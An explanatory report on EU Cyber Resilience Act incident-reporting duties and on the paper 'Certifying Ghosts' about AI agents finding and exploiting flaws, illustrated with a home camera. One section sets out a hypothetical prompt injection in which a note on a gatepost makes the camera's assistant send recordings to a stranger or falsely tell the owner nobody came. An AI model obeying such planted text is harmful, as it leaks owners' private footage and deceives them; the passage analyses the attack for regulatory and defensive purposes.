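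### Reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report two kinds of event, including for products already on the market.

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether the maker suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken, advice for users | Nature of the incident, initial assessment, measures taken, advice for users |
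| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The maker files each report on a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The team also gives market surveillance authorities the information they need. In exceptional cases it can delay sharing the details, for example if wider circulation would create a serious risk.

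ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says makers must enter reports through the platform's own interface, because the platform does not yet accept them directly from other software. The platform also can't yet take voluntary reports, such as one about a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited.

The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. If the maker is too slow, the response team can tell them. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready*, an alert from the law firm Skadden, that the reports themselves will not usually become public. They add that the duty to report does not strictly require the maker to fix anything.

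The reporting rules leave a gap for older products. The 14-day deadline for the final report starts only when a fix or mitigation exists, and the CRA does not require one for a camera placed on the market before December 2027. The maker could send the first two notifications, leave the vulnerability unaddressed, and never have to submit a final report.

### What triggers a report

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The cases below apply this definition, and the one for severe incidents, to the home camera.

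| Event | Must the maker report it? |
|---|---|
| A researcher demonstrates a flaw through the maker's bug-bounty programme | No, unless there is evidence of a malicious attack |
| A laboratory working for the maker finds a flaw | No, with the same exception |
| A flaw in the camera appears in a public database | Not for that reason alone |
| A customer's records show that an intruder used a flaw to watch the camera | Yes |
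| Someone breaks into the update server and could send malicious firmware | Probably, as a severe incident |
| The maker already knew of the attacks before 11 September 2026 | No |

A flaw in a shared component is harder to classify. SAFECode, a software industry group, advises makers to ask whether the flaw was exploited in their own product or only in other products that use the component.

The deadlines run from when the maker becomes aware that someone is exploiting the flaw. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission said that a maker must assess a suspicious event immediately, and that it counts as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" of the exploitation. A vague complaint therefore does not start the 24 hours, but the maker cannot postpone the deadline by leaving the complaint unread.

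The CRA's reporting duty does not require makers to look for attacks. According to the FAQs, a maker might learn of an attack from customer complaints, security researchers or the product's own data, but it need not monitor these channels to meet the duty, so a maker that keeps few records will have less to report.

### Whether a planted notice would count

Suppose a burglar tapes a notice to a gatepost telling the home camera's assistant to send recordings to a certain address, and the assistant does so. The burglar is a malicious actor and does not have the owner's permission. Whether the flaw is in the camera is less clear, because another company built the language model that followed the notice.

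However, the maker's own software sent the clip without the owner's approval, so the attack would almost certainly trigger a report. It would probably also count as a severe incident, because it affected the camera's ability to keep sensitive recordings confidential.

The same trick would not be reportable if a researcher tried it on their own camera. If the notice only made the assistant tell the owner that nobody had come to the door, the rule on severe incidents would fit better, because it covers the integrity of important functions as well as stolen data.

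Finding the evidence may be harder than classifying the attack. The records could show the assistant making an ordinary sharing request, which it is allowed to do. Someone would have to compare the request with the recording and spot the notice.

The maker would also have to decide what to report as the vulnerability. If it reported one particular notice, it might need to file another report whenever an attacker found a new wording. A single report that the assistant can share clips without approval could cover all these attacks and would point to the most reliable fix.

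### Who checks products already on sale

Market surveillance authorities inspected 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 products across an EU population of roughly 450 million. Connected cameras can only have been a small part of these. Authorities cannot order withdrawals or recalls for breaches of the CRA's product requirements until those requirements apply in December 2027, but they can already act under the radio equipment rules.

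Other organisations also have some role after sale, but few of them routinely look for new flaws.

| Organisation | What it does after sale |
|---|---|
| UK product safety regulator | Checks some products and policies; it completed more than 100 product assessments in the year to March 2026 |
| US label administrators | Nothing yet, because no product carries the Cyber Trust Mark |
| China's label institute | Cancels a filing if the label no longer matches the camera's security |
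| Common Criteria certification bodies | Review changes that the maker submits, and can withdraw certificates |
| AIUC, for certified AI agents | Repeats its technical tests every quarter |

If a manufacturer declares its own camera compliant and the camera has no label, authorities may never check it unless a complaint or incident report draws attention to it. Independent researchers and consumer groups examine some popular models, and attackers look for flaws in whichever models they choose. The CRA's reporting system should help authorities decide where to look, but mostly after someone has exploited a flaw.

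### The four premises of *Certifying Ghosts*

In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that AI agents able to find and exploit flaws have made the CRA's approach obsolete. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which sells the kind of defensive AI the paper recommends. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully.

According to the paper, the CRA rests on the unstated assumptions that finding flaws is slow human work, that a product's exploitable flaws can be known when it enters the market, that exploitation is a distinct event, and that fixes keep pace with discovery. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can adapt to losing the first assumption but not the other three.

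There is good evidence that discoveries of security flaws are no longer scarce. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% of the planted flaws, plus 18 real ones that were previously unknown. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The CRA can accommodate large numbers of flaws up to a point, because it lets makers deal with the most dangerous ones first.

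Mayoral-Vilches argues that an agent could find a flaw a week after the maker's assessment, for roughly $100 per attempt. The camera would still have had no "known" exploitable vulnerability when it went on sale, but its owner would learn very little from that. This is a fair criticism of relying on what the maker knows, but examiners could never list all of a product's flaws either, as EUCLEAK shows. A maker can also run the same agent before the sale and remove whatever it finds. The problem is worse for cameras already in people's homes when a better agent appears.

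The argument about exploitation is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches expects automated attacks to become so constant that evidence of exploitation will be "either everywhere" or nowhere. But a program that tries every camera on the internet exploits a flaw only when it succeeds. According to Clubic, attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches says the share is falling, from about 1.5% to under 1%. Both figures suggest that known exploitation is still limited to a small minority of flaws, so it remains selective enough to trigger reporting.

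Even if the percentage of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays the same, a larger total can mean more work. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities include about 1,400 exploited ones, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The count excludes undetected attacks, and planted instructions may be especially easy to miss.

### Where the 771 days come from

Mayoral-Vilches bases the claim that fixes cannot keep pace mainly on the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploit:

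| Year of disclosure | Median time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days |
| 2021 | 68 days |
| 2023 | 5.3 days |
| 2025 | 0 days |

Mayoral-Vilches took the figures from a 1 July 2026 snapshot of Zero Day Clock, a public website that combined 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits from ten sources. The data include only flaws with a known exploit, so the figures do not mean that attackers can use a typical new flaw on the day it becomes public. The site dates the first public exploit, which may be a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack. The zero is also partly due to rounding, because an exploit that appears on the day of disclosure counts as zero days.

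The median delay for recent years can also be too low, because it leaves out flaws that attackers have not exploited yet. By 1 July 2026, a flaw disclosed in January 2025 had been public for at most 18 months, so no flaw from 2025 could yet show a delay of 771 days. Suppose that, of every 100 flaws that attackers exploit, they exploit 40 on the day of disclosure and 60 after three years. The true median would be three years, but a count made after 18 months would include only the first 40 and give a median of zero.

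This bias probably exaggerates the fall but doesn't explain all of it. The median for flaws from 2021 was already down to 68 days, even though those flaws had been public for at least four and a half years by the snapshot date.

Mayoral-Vilches also checked the trend against the EU's vulnerability database, where the median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 5 days for those from 2023. This check dates exploitation differently, but it is not independent evidence. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that 1,628 of the 1,632 records also appear in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, one of Zero Day Clock's sources.

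The figures also do not show that AI caused the change. Mayoral-Vilches notes that most of the fall came before general-purpose security agents were in use, and argues that AI removes whatever time defenders had left. For the home camera, a monthly update may be too slow for the flaws attackers care about most. An urgent automatic update can still protect many owners, because the first exploit does not reach every camera at once.

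*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were fixed. Some reports may have been too recent for a fix, but finding flaws faster does not by itself make products safer.

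### Whether the law promised lasting security

The CRA certifies a process and does not guarantee that a product will stay secure. Mayoral-Vilches accepts this obvious reply to *Certifying Ghosts* as a description of the law, but argues that the process loses its value if a product can become exploitable days after passing its assessment.

That conclusion goes too far. The paper emphasises that only a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, but new knowledge can trigger other duties. The maker must update its risk assessment as appropriate during the support period. If it has reason to believe the camera no longer meets the requirements, it must correct the problem immediately or withdraw or recall the camera. The maker could therefore have to act when a new AI tool makes a previously impractical attack easy, even if the camera has not changed. A shop that knows a camera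 does not conform must also stop selling it until the maker has corrected the problem.

The weakness is that the maker usually decides whether the new tool matters, and nobody outside the company has to check that decision. Even if the certification is accurate, many buyers will also wrongly assume that the CE marking describes their camera as it is today. A public record of when the maker last tested the current version would help correct that impression.

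### Continuous assessment

Mayoral-Vilches wants continuous testing and defence to supplement the one-time assessment. AI agents, supervised by people, would repeatedly attack the product, and makers would fix the vulnerabilities the agents found. Regulators would keep an up-to-date description of what attackers can do, and a major change in it would reopen the assessment. The score that Common Criteria evaluators use to measure the difficulty of an attack could be a starting point, since it already depends partly on the tools available.

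The paper tests the defensive part with Alias Robotics' own product, which combines a firewall and other conventional protections with an AI agent. With the product in place, the share of objectives an attacker achieved fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The comparison does not show how much the AI agent added to the conventional protections.

The robots are also poor examples of products that became insecure after passing an assessment, because a competent examiner should have rejected them before sale. Mayoral-Vilches calls the unprotected versions "conformant", but all the humanoids shared the same built-in encryption keys, and the mower left a debugging service open without a login.

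In the paper's 23 simulated contests between AI agents, defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion.

Searching for vulnerabilities cost about $152 per task in the 2025 US competition, which gives a rough idea of what a manufacturer would pay. If the home camera's maker ran one such task on each of the camera's five parts every week, it would pay about $39,500 a year. That is 4 cents per camera for a company with a million cameras in use, but about $8 for one with 5,000. Monthly searches would cut the smaller company's cost to less than $2 per camera a year. These figures leave out the cost of engineers to confirm each finding, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. The evidence on unfixed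 flaws suggests that this work needs the money most.

The maker is best placed to run the searches because it has the source code and can release updates. The CRA already requires "effective and regular" tests, so the Commission could recommend AI-assisted searches in guidance without waiting for a new law. But a maker that finds an embarrassing flaw may play it down. A laboratory would be more independent, though it would need access to every new version and someone would have to pay it.

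Market surveillance authorities could provide a cheaper outside check. An authority could buy one camera in a shop and run an agent on its firmware, and the results would apply to every camera with the same firmware version. It could then ask the maker why it had missed or not fixed any vulnerabilities the agent found. This seems a better first step than requiring every maker to install a defensive agent in its products, because such an agent would need extensive access to the devices it protects and, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, would give attackers a new target.

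Searching the firmware would not show whether the camera's assistant obeys a planted notice, a question *Certifying Ghosts* deliberately does not address. The maker would need to test the assistant separately.
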